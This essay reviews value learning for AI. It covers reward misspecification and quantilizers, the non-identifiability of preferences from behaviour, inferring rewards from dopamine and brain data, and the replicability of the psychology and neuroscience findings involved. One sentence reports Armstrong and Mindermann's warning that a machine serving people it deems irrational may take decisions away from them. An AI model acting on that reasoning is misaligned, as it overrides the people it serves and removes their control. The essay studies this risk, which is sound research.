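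Cross and colleagues proved a general version for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose the test requires the machine's values to be within a small tolerance of human values in all but a small fraction of cases. However strict the test, some set of values passes it and still leads to the worst possible outcome as the machine's power to optimise grows. They construct such values by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst state of the world. Like the strange slider user, the spike is artificial, and they stress that they have shown only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

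Their third result is less contrived and closer to the proposals in the previous section. Suppose the machine values everything people care about, and always prefers more of each good thing, but has the exchange rates between them wrong. A restaurant machine might value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate, it could buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food. Cross and colleagues proved that the harm depends on which outcomes are efficient, meaning nobody could improve one good thing without giving up some of another. If people would consider some efficient outcome terrible, some exchange rates would make the machine aim for it.

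A machine that optimised for the seven mammalian drives could go badly wrong even if neuroscience confirmed every one of them, because the list does not include weights.

Cross and colleagues suggest building machines that optimise less. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the one it ranks highest. If it picked from the top tenth, it would usually miss a very thin spike. It would help less in the restaurant, because with the wrong exchange rate most of the top tenth would be menus that fill the tables but disappoint the customers.

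## What choices alone cannot reveal and what brain recordings add

All the learners described so far assumed a behavioural model. A machine could instead try to learn the behavioural model and the reward function together by watching what people do. Skalse and Abate mention an experiment in which researchers learned the two in separate steps and met serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour is difficult in principle, because many combinations of wants and ways of choosing could explain any behaviour.

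The problem is identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of the available kind could single out one answer. Some failures of identifiability are harmless, such as not knowing the overall scale of the rewards. Others can be resolved with more varied observations. A commuter who always takes the bus may like buses or may dislike the walk to the station, and watching the same commuter in another city could show which. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards learned in several environments carry over to new ones, even if the reward function is not completely identified, as long as the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

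Results of this kind assume that the learner knows how people choose, but even that knowledge is not always enough. Psychologists think most people discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such people generally contains too little information about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

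### One choice and four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it did not know how people choose. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which together give the person's policy, p(R). The planner, another name for the true behavioural model, is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, haste, bias and weakness of will.

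Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the learner is given the person's full policy, meaning exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. This is far more data than any real learner could have, and the only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

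Take a man who sets his alarm for six so that he can go running, then presses snooze when it rings. Most people would say that he wants to be fit and also wants to sleep, and that at six in the morning he gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit his behaviour equally well:

- With the indifferent planner, the man wants nothing. Every outcome has a reward of 0, and he presses snooze because his planner produces that action whatever the rewards are.
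- With the greedy planner, whatever he does in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so he is perfectly rational and pressing snooze is exactly what he wanted.
- With the anti-greedy planner, whatever he does has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. He always takes the action with the lowest reward, so he hates pressing snooze and does it for that reason.

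A machine designed to help him would act differently depending on which pair it assumed. With the indifferent planner, it would have no reason to do anything for him. With the greedy planner, it would try to keep him doing what he would have done anyway. With the anti-greedy planner, it would try to stop him from doing everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much a machine could lose. Suppose that getting the man out of bed is worth 1 to him and letting him sleep is worth −1. The opposite values also fit his behaviour if paired with a different planner. If the machine gets him up, it loses nothing under the original values and 2 under the opposite ones. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average under either. It cannot guarantee a smaller loss, because its losses under a reward function and its opposite always add up to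 the gap between the best and worst results. So whatever the machine does, there is a compatible reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the theorem, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but a physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's values can also make the same predictions, but a machine that maximises one may do something that is terrible according to the other.

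Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The three degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum length. Each needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than that program, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour.

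They argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. Some participants in a study of gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

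This is the weakest part of the paper, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest program for it might work by simulating what a person wants and the biased way they pursue it. In that case the sensible pair would be about as short as any other, and the degenerate pairs would have to contain a copy of it. This could be true even though the sensible pair is complicated, as long as nothing shorter produces the same behaviour.

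Their result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour is identical and the program is only a couple of minus signs longer. A strict preference for the shorter program might still favour the original, but that depends on the programming language, since the reversed version could be shorter in a language built around minimising penalties.

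Excluding the degenerate pairs by name does not help either, because planners can be combined, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. The man with the alarm clock, for example, might be indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as part of its complexity, and found that the degenerate pairs still do well by that measure.

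They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could deduce from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. People evidently have such assumptions and largely share them. For example, Armstrong notes in a later essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that people often agree about whether someone is angry, and agree that being drunk impairs judgement. For this reason Armstrong describes value learning as impossible in theory but doable in practice.

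### What a successful prediction can show

The tea drinker picked tea 73% of the time, with tea worth 2, coffee worth 1 and β equal to 1. If tea is worth −2, coffee is worth −1 and β is −1, the Boltzmann formula gives the same 73%, because it depends only on β multiplied by the reward. The negative values describe someone who prefers coffee but tends to choose the drink they like less.

A model can therefore predict every choice as well as possible and still have the person's values backwards. Testing it on new choices would not help, since both versions give the same probability to each one. If a researcher starts with odds of nine to one against the backwards version, the odds will still be nine to one after a million cups. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. This assumes that people tend to choose what they want, which is a normative assumption even though it seems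 obvious.

Other errors are possible even under that assumption. A reply to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but would prefer not to need it. A machine might correctly classify the coffee as a kind of mistake. It might also classify other people's failure to take heroin as a mistake, because those who try heroin go on to want more of it. Either conclusion can fit everything a person does, given a suitable account of their irrationality.

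The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine shows someone a misleading advertisement and the person buys the product. The machine could infer either that the person likes the product or that the advertisement overrode the person's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a machine that serves the wants of people it considers irrational may have reason to take decisions away from them.

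These results limit what prediction can show about the candidate models. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice and allowed the rewards to change over time. Mice hunting crickets seemed to switch between a small set of objectives, and the models predicted actions that the researchers had not used to fit them. This is good evidence for the combination of rewards and planner. But a model with every reward reversed and a planner that sought the lowest reward would have predicted the same actions, and only common sense about mice and crickets rules it out.

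How much a learner needs to be told is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers might tell a machine that anchoring (the effect of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements) is a bias, and that people are at least weakly rational. The machine could then interpret psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, and learn the rest from them.

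In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The brain reuses its parts, so the moral concern with purity draws on the emotion of disgust. Anchoring bias is also formally very similar to a taste. A machine without a basic grasp of these categories might read all of psychology and learn who wrote which papers without learning to tell the categories apart.

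Language models provide some evidence for the optimistic scenario. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the judge could often recognise a textbook bias in a rater's answer. But the literature already labels textbook biases as mistakes, and cases where people disagree are harder.

Sammy Martin, replying to Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to approve of more patient choices than the ones they make, so a difference between approval and behavior could reveal a bias. This comparison would reduce the number of labels a learner needs, although someone would still have to say whether the approval or the behavior was biased.

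### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern what a person does in each situation. Two people could behave identically while their brains produced the behaviour in different ways, so brain recordings might show which explanation of that behaviour is right.

An appendix to their paper illustrates this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls rather than folding. Perhaps she wants money and infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob's affection, hopes to flatter him by losing a large pot, and infers from his confidence that she will probably lose.

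If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show why she acted as she did. Two possible programs give the same output in this hand for opposite reasons. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

Watching Alice in other situations, such as when she glimpses Bob's cards, would normally settle whether she wants Bob or money, too. Armstrong replies in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that this works because people already assume a great deal about each other. An agent could want Bob but act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, though it would not be recognisably human. Beliefs add to the uncertainty, because Alice's reasons depend on what she thinks Bob is holding. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an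 agent's behaviour leaves uncertain about its model of the world, and therefore about what it might do when circumstances change.

Reading the code helps only if the labels in it are right. In Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, one part of Alice's program produces a higher number when Bob looks confident. That number might measure how good she expects his cards to be or, if she thinks he is a bluffer, how bad. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If it rises after Bob turns out to have had a good hand, it probably estimates how good his hand is. He thinks fMRI could help with this in people because it shows, to some extent, how the brain handles particular concepts.

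Commenting on the 2020 essay, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a function that derived the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. That seems right, since a brain model does not come with its parts labeled as preferences or beliefs.

Armstrong proposed such a label in the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People often imagine a situation and mark some of its possible outcomes as better or worse. Armstrong calls the imagined situation and its marks a proto-preference. A researcher who found proto-preferences in the brain would have information that behaviour alone does not contain, but would still need the normative assumption that the marks, once reconciled with each other, are what the person really prefers.

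A critic in the same discussion objected that even proto-preferences cannot be identified without further assumptions. Someone who imagines a friend's point of view has a model of the friend in their head, including the friend's likes and dislikes, which a researcher would need some way to exclude. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to manage this within ten years, but the critic still considered the approach the most promising one for value learning. Armstrong accepted that the neuroscience was for now at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

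Inferring values from brain data still requires assumptions, but they may be easier to check than those needed to infer values from behaviour alone. A learner that sees only behaviour needs assumptions about how people make mistakes in countless situations. With access to the brain, it instead needs an assumption about which processes count as valuing. Researchers can at least compare a proposed answer with what those processes respond to and what happens when they are disrupted.

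Brain recordings have already helped researchers choose between models that behaviour could not separate. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options whose chances of reward switched from time to time. Several models explained the choices about equally well, but dopamine recordings favoured those in which a mouse tracks how likely each option is to be the better one at that moment. This result concerns the planner, however. The experimenters controlled the rewards, so they knew what the mice were working for without the recordings.

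### Working back from dopamine

The proposal that Mineault and colleagues discuss, to work back from prediction errors to rewards, means rearranging the formula for the error. With s and s′ for the situations before and after an event:

r = error − γV(s′) + V(s)

Suppose the recorded error is 0.3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The person expected 1.0 from the situation they were in and expects 0.8 from the new one. The reward is then 0.3 − (0.9 × 0.8) + 1.0, or 0.58.

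The recording provides only the error, so researchers have to get the two expectations from another source. If they set V(s′) at 1.0 instead of 0.8, the calculated reward is 0.40. If they set it at 1.5, the calculated reward is −0.05, which makes a pleasant event look slightly unpleasant.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a similar subtraction for animals, using quantities inferred from behaviour instead of dopamine. It calculates V with a formula based on the learner's own estimates of how good each action is, so the recovered reward again depends on an unmeasured expectation. The formula is practical only for a limited set of distinct situations, so the researchers checked the recovered rewards only in experiments of that kind.

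Better estimates of V would not be enough to fix the reward, because the errors are compatible with many different combinations of r and V. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtract Φ from V:

new error = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

new error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Every Φ cancels, so the error does not change. In the example, let Φ be 1 before the event and 0 after it. The reward becomes 0.58 − 1 = −0.42, V(s) becomes 0, and V(s′) stays at 0.8. The error is then −0.42 + 0.72 − 0 = 0.3, as before. A person who found the event rewarding and a person who found it unpleasant could therefore produce identical recordings throughout their lives.

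This matters less if the aim is to choose actions for someone. The Φ terms are of the same kind as the package of rewards on the scenic route, so both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A consistent mistake about V cancels out too. Overestimating V(s′) by 0.2 lowers the inferred reward for this step by 0.18, but raises it for the next step by 0.2, which is worth 0.18 after discounting. A machine that knew every prediction error and the correct discount factor could work out which policy is best under a person's rewards without knowing V.

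That would tell researchers more than behaviour does, because a prediction error is either positive or negative. A burst of dopamine means that things went better than expected, which would rule out the reversed reward function. But treating a burst as a sign of something good for the person is a normative assumption that researchers cannot get from the recording.

In practice, the person's expectations would also have to stay fixed while researchers recorded the errors for every action the person might take. In a familiar setting, the errors for usual actions should average about zero, however much the person enjoys the results, so most of the information would have to come from actions the person seldom takes. Mineault and colleagues add that these circuits carry a mixture of signals. If the machine also used the wrong discount factor, the Φ terms would no longer cancel and could lead to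 the same large errors as the scenic route.

Few studies have combined inverse reinforcement learning with brain data. According to Mineault and colleagues, researchers have generally inferred rewards from behaviour and then compared them with brain activity, without using prediction errors in the inference. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows this pattern with mice. Its inferred rewards tracked recorded dopamine better when the method allowed them to follow a skewed random distribution, as dopamine does.

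That comparison builds on *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, in which researchers recorded dopamine while mice explored freely. They then trained a simulated mouse to choose its next movement to maximize dopamine, and it reproduced the real mice's choices.

Both studies treat dopamine as the reward, whereas the calculation above treats it as an error. In the numerical example, the reward would be 0.3 on one reading and 0.58 on the other. Which reading is closer to the truth is disputed, and the behaviour of the mice does not easily show which is right. A prediction error is the reward plus γV(s′) − V(s), and this added term has the same form as the Φ terms. An animal that maximised its prediction errors would therefore behave like one that maximised its rewards, provided that V stayed fixed and the discount factor was the same. The simulated mouse's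 success is decent evidence that dopamine guides behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the mice were pursuing.

### Comparing artificial networks with brains

Another approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network most resembles the brain. If a network trained to predict the next word matched brain activity better than any other, that would suggest that the brain has the same objective. Researchers usually measure the match by how well a network's internal activity predicts brain recordings from people or animals who see or hear the same things.

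The results have not singled out one training objective. The vision scores that Mineault and colleagues found almost flat come from Brain-Score, a public benchmark, and cover nine sets of recordings. Image classifiers had even become less like the brain as their accuracy improved. Networks that learn from unlabelled images match the visual system about as well as networks trained with labels, so the match does not show which kind of training more closely resembles the brain's.

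The problem is clearest in a language study they cite, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of English-only speakers listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted that activity equally well, although the listeners were obviously not translating from German. The match probably reflects useful features of language that both tasks require a network to learn.

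Mineault and colleagues suggest several reasons why the scores fail to distinguish between networks. Most of the networks came from engineering projects and already had similar internal activity. The fitted mapping from network to brain often has far more adjustable weights than there are recordings, and seemingly minor changes to the scoring can reorder the rankings. They recommend choosing images and sounds on which rival networks disagree, and testing a wider range of training objectives. These steps would help identify the right objective if it is among the candidates, but they would not separate objectives that produce the same internal activity.

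This evidence bears only indirectly on values, because nearly all of it concerns perception and language. But vision is an easier case than value, since researchers can control exactly what a person sees and have a fairly good idea of what the visual system is for. Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful about experiments in flies, where researchers have combined trained networks with a complete wiring diagram and direct manipulation of the circuits. At the time of their paper, nobody had such a diagram for any mammal.

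## Whether the findings replicate

A brain recording can help a machine infer someone's values only if the research used to interpret it is sound. Sarma and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and made replication the centre of their plan. Replicating a study means repeating it with new data to see whether its finding recurs.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes replication from two checks that use the original data. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data, which catches coding and reporting errors. Testing robustness means running other reasonable analyses on the same data, which shows how much the result depends on the original researchers' choices. Neither check can reveal that the original participants happened to be unusual, so researchers also need new data.

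In *Replication Studies*, Lakens also distinguishes direct replications, which copy the original methods as closely as possible, from conceptual ones, which deliberately change something to test how far the finding extends. A value-learning machine would need findings that pass both, because it will be used with people outside the laboratory. But when a conceptual replication fails, it is hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the change caused the failure.

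### How often published findings replicate

The best recent estimate comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, and reviewers checked each plan in advance. A claim counted as replicated if the new result showed the same pattern and was statistically significant, meaning it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no effect.

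By that standard, 55.1% of the claims replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure was 49.3% when each paper counted equally. The rate for psychology was similar, at 49.0% of 58 papers. In about a tenth of all the papers, the new result was statistically significant in the opposite direction.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. In a typical study, the share of variation in one variable accounted for by another therefore fell from about 6% to about 1%.

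Much of this shrinkage probably comes from journals publishing mostly significant results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the findings reported in a sample of 200 papers were significant. The typical original study had 206 participants, and at that size an observed correlation must be about 0.14 or higher to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every study of that size that reaches significance has overestimated it.

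Some of the failed replications probably tested effects that exist but are small. The typical replication had 545 participants, which made it almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original study had reported, but it had only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

The replication rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined effect was significant. That test is lenient because the pool includes the original data, and SCORE had selected only positive results.

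Lakens (2026) argues in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* that only two of these criteria matter, because researchers should use a replication to answer the original study's question again. They are whether researchers can make the same claim using the same statistical rule and whether the effect is of similar size.

Value learning needs both answers, though not always equally. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias often did well even if it assumed the wrong strength. A bias that replicates in a weaker form could therefore still be useful. But if a finding is used to set the exchange rate between two things people care about, the rate depends on the size of the effect, and it would be badly wrong if the effect shrank by more than half.

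López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE results and found that one original study and one replication are often not enough to determine whether a finding replicated. At typical sample sizes, none of the 13 criteria could reliably distinguish success from failure. The reanalysis combined each pair of studies using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, but they still ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. So more of the claims may be true than the headline replication rate suggests, but the effects are mostly much smaller than the original papers reported.

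Other SCORE teams tried the easier checks, which reuse a paper's original data. They could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. Of 143 papers they tested, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data in their own way. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, though 74% led to the same conclusion.

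These papers are at least eight years old, and psychology has changed its practices since. But *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports problems in newer papers too. For that study, 67 teams checked 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final datasets but only 28.4% from the raw data, partly because fewer than half of the authors had shared all their raw data or the code that cleaned it. About a quarter of the articles had an error that could affect the results or their interpretation.

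Three quarters of the articles included a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect or analyse the data. This is supposed to stop them from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want. But 42 of the 50 preregistered articles departed from the plan, and 17 of those disclosed none of their departures.

### Seventy analyses of one brain scan dataset

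A general replication rate is a poor guide to any particular finding, and researchers have studied the value signal in the vmPFC far more than most effects. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, tested how much results about this signal depend on who analyses the data.

The researchers used fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, each with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. For one group, the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss. For the other, gains and losses covered the same range. They gave the data to 70 teams, nearly all of which had published fMRI work, and asked them to test nine hypotheses by their usual methods. For eight of the hypotheses, the table shows the share of teams that reported a significant result.

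| Hypothesis | Gains up to twice the losses | Gains and losses in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Amygdala activity rises with the possible loss | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The ninth hypothesis was that the amygdala, a region often linked to fear, would respond more strongly to losses in the same-range group. It also got 5.7%.

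No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On each hypothesis, an average of a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, which is roughly midway between full agreement and random answers. At least four teams found support for each of the nine hypotheses, so a researcher who tried enough methods could have found support for any of them.

The teams agreed more about the brain maps than about the yes-or-no answers. Within the largest cluster of teams for each hypothesis, the average correlation between maps was 0.44 to 0.85. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found support for four hypotheses: vmPFC activity fell with possible losses in both groups, and activity in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with possible gains in the same-range group. The vmPFC's response to losses was therefore the most stable result. A machine would probably use a graded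 signal rather than a yes or no, so the pooled maps matter more for value learning than the teams' yes-or-no answers.

Some disagreements were more serious than those over thresholds. For gains in the first group, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to most other teams' maps. Four of the seven had failed to separate the response to the size of the gain from the brain's general response to doing the task. Value regions tend to become less active during a task, so the mistake reversed the sign of the result. If someone trained a language model on a vmPFC signal, as Donoso proposes, a similar mistake could push the model towards what people value less.

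A popular explanation of why people avoid losses is that losses frighten them, which predicts a response in the amygdala. Nearly all the teams failed to find that response, and pooling their maps did not reveal it either. Fear may still play a part, but a model builder should not use amygdala activity to measure how much someone dreads a loss.

Researchers in the field were much too optimistic about how often teams would find the effects. Before the results were public, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues let researchers bet on the percentage of teams that would find each one. People who had taken part in the analysis predicted 60% on average and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true average was 28%.

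### The value signal and self-control

The 70 teams all analyzed data from the same people, so their agreement cannot show that a result would recur in anyone else. In *Can we have a second helping?* (2022), Scholz, Chan and colleagues collected new data to replicate an influential 2009 study of food choice by Todd Hare and colleagues.

In the original study, 37 people in a scanner rated foods for taste and healthiness, then chose between each food and a neutral one. Hare and colleagues reported that vmPFC activity tracked how much people wanted each food and, in people with good self-control, also reflected how healthy the food was. They also reported that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), a region associated with deliberate control, was more active when people resisted temptation, and concluded that it adjusted the value signal in favour of long-term goals.

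In Scholz and colleagues' preregistered replication with 80 people in the Netherlands, vmPFC activity again rose with how much participants wanted the food, whether or not they exercised self-control. The result remained significant under a stricter statistical correction than the original analysis had used. But the signal was much weaker when the researchers averaged it over the whole region instead of picking each person's most responsive spot, so using the region as a general measure of value will require more data than the 2009 paper implied.

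The evidence for a link with healthiness was weaker. The link was barely significant in the 15 participants with good self-control and absent in the other 65. But the difference between the two groups was not significant, and Hare and colleagues had not reported a test of it.

Scholz and colleagues did not replicate the claimed effect of prefrontal control. When they compared the groups across the whole brain, they found no extra dlPFC activity during successful self-control. The only differences were in the opposite direction, and those were not significant under the stricter correction. Evidence that the dlPFC acts on the vmPFC was mixed. Only 6 of the 80 participants met the original definition of good self-control, and only 15 met the looser definition the researchers had preregistered, so they could have missed a modest effect.

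This failure matters for value learning. If the dlPFC became active whenever long-term goals overruled an impulse, a machine could use that activity to work out which of a person's wants were impulses. It could have helped with the man who sets his alarm to go running and then presses snooze. Scholz and colleagues' results fit a simpler account, in which people weigh taste and health together in a single sum. On that account, brain activity does not mark either one as the deeper value.

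Both of these fMRI studies looked mainly at how activity changes within a person from one option to the next. Studies that link differences between brains to differences between people have replicated less well. In a Live Science report, *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated*, MacKenzie (2026) describes several foundational brain imaging studies whose findings did not hold up in later research. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues examined links between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability. According to InSight+, an Australian medical magazine, they found that even a study with 2,000 participants had only about a 25% chance of replicating, and a more typical one with fewer than 500 had about 5%. Predicting someone's values profile from a brain scan would face the same difficulty, in addition to any instability in the values scores.

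### Oxytocin and trust

Sarma and Hay associate CARE, one of the mammalian drives they list, with the hormone oxytocin. The best-known evidence that oxytocin affects how people treat strangers is a 2005 study of the trust game. In this game, a player can send money to someone who may return a share of the profit or keep it all. Men who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray sent more.

Later results were inconsistent. According to a review quoted in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate the finding by 2015. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reported two more failures, one with 95 participants. Both studies used a task that measures trust by how securely people close an envelope of confidential information. An earlier study using this task had found one of oxytocin's largest effects on behaviour. The new samples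 were large enough to rule out an effect of that size but not a small one.

Fehr, Declerck and colleagues (2020) then ran a much larger test, *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Half got oxytocin and half a placebo. Some played the trust game anonymously, while others first sat at a table with the people they might play against, much as in the original study. The researchers had predicted that oxytocin would increase trust most after this contact, but it had no such effect. In their account of the work, *Oxytocin and Trust*, they conclude that the answer is "no" if the claim is that oxytocin increases trust in all people and all situations.

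The researchers noticed that oxytocin seemed to increase trust among men who were distrustful to begin with, but only when they played anonymously. They advised caution because they had not predicted this, and a search through enough subgroups will usually turn up an effect by chance.

A preregistered test has since supported the hint. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) recruited 359 distrustful men and found that oxytocin increased their trust by roughly 15%. Their working paper on the same study, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025), added 219 distrustful participants from an earlier sample and reported a 16.9% increase.

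This is good evidence for a narrow claim, although only men took part and the team overlaps heavily with the one that ran the 2020 study. It is also unclear what oxytocin changes. Fehr told the University of Zurich that oxytocin might strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. A value learner would have to treat these differently, because the first is a belief about other people and the second is closer to a value.

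### Reaction times and moral judgement

Another influential finding is that people who say it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others usually take longer to answer than those who say it is wrong. The psychologist Joshua Greene explained this by proposing that a fast, intuitive system produces the objection to pushing, and a slower, reflective one sometimes overrides it based on the number of lives saved. If that were right, response times could help a machine separate people's considered moral judgements from their reflexes.

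*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) considers another explanation, that people tend to be slowest when two answers appeal to them about equally. Most people lean against pushing, so many of those who say yes found the decision difficult. On a dilemma where most people lean towards sacrificing one person, those who refuse should be slower.

Baron and Gürçay (2015), in *Meta-analysis of response-time tests*, tried to separate the two accounts by looking at cases where a given person was equally likely to give either answer. In these cases, a yes should still take longer if reflection has to correct an earlier intuition, but both answers should take about the same time if the two responses compete from the start. In the version published in 2017, which covered 26 datasets, the times were the same overall.

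Experiments that interfere with reflection have also given the theory little support. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) put people under time pressure or gave them something else to keep in mind while they judged moral dilemmas. They found no evidence that either changed the judgements of more than 1,400 participants in three countries. Butterfill, in notes on moral psychology, counts this result against the two-system theory, but points out that Baron and Gürçay's analysis tests only the version in which intuition comes first and reflection corrects it. Other versions remain possible. Even so, this evidence does not justify a machine treating a slow moral judgement as a more considered one.

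### Choosing what to replicate first

Replication is expensive, especially when it needs a scanner, and nobody can retest every finding that a model of human values relies on. Sarma and colleagues suggested starting with "linchpin" results but left the choice of results to nomination and debate.

The 2009 food study was a good candidate for replication because it had more than 2,000 citations, a small sample and no direct replication. An error in it could have affected many later studies, since other researchers had used it to decide which brain regions to examine, to choose where to apply magnetic stimulation and to explain results in animals.

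The more findings a model needs, the less likely they are all to replicate. Suppose a model needs five separate findings to be true, and each has a 49% chance of replicating, the average for SCORE papers. If the chances are independent, all five will replicate about 3% of the time. Even at 76% each, all five will replicate only about a quarter of the time. The central findings of a well-studied field may do better than average, but it still makes sense to start with the finding the model most clearly cannot work without. If that one fails to replicate, there is no need to fund the other four replications.

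Forecasts could help to order the list, because replication is most informative where forecasters are unsure. Two SCORE projects asked people to predict which findings would replicate, and their best methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. Three automated methods were not consistently accurate. Researchers overestimated nearly everything in the brain scan bets, which is a reason for caution, but forecasts that are too optimistic about every finding can still be useful for ranking them.

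It makes sense to do the quicker checks first. Rerunning the original code takes little time when the authors have shared it, and if several teams cannot find an fMRI result in the original scans, there is little reason to collect new ones. Results that pass these checks still need to be tested on new data, because the SCORE researchers found that their measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

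When researchers collect new data, they should plan for a smaller effect than the original paper reported. A study needs about 165 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but about 1,050 for a correlation of 0.10. A failed replication that used the original sample size may leave everyone as uncertain as before.

### Findings that replicate and still mislead

Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure, so that the result recurs but its interpretation is wrong. Scholz and colleagues found a clear case of this in their own data.

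The dlPFC effect did replicate when Scholz and colleagues analyzed their new scans with one of the methods that Hare and colleagues had used in 2009. This method finds the spot within the dlPFC where each participant's activity differs most between successful and failed self-control, then tests whether the average difference at those spots is above zero.

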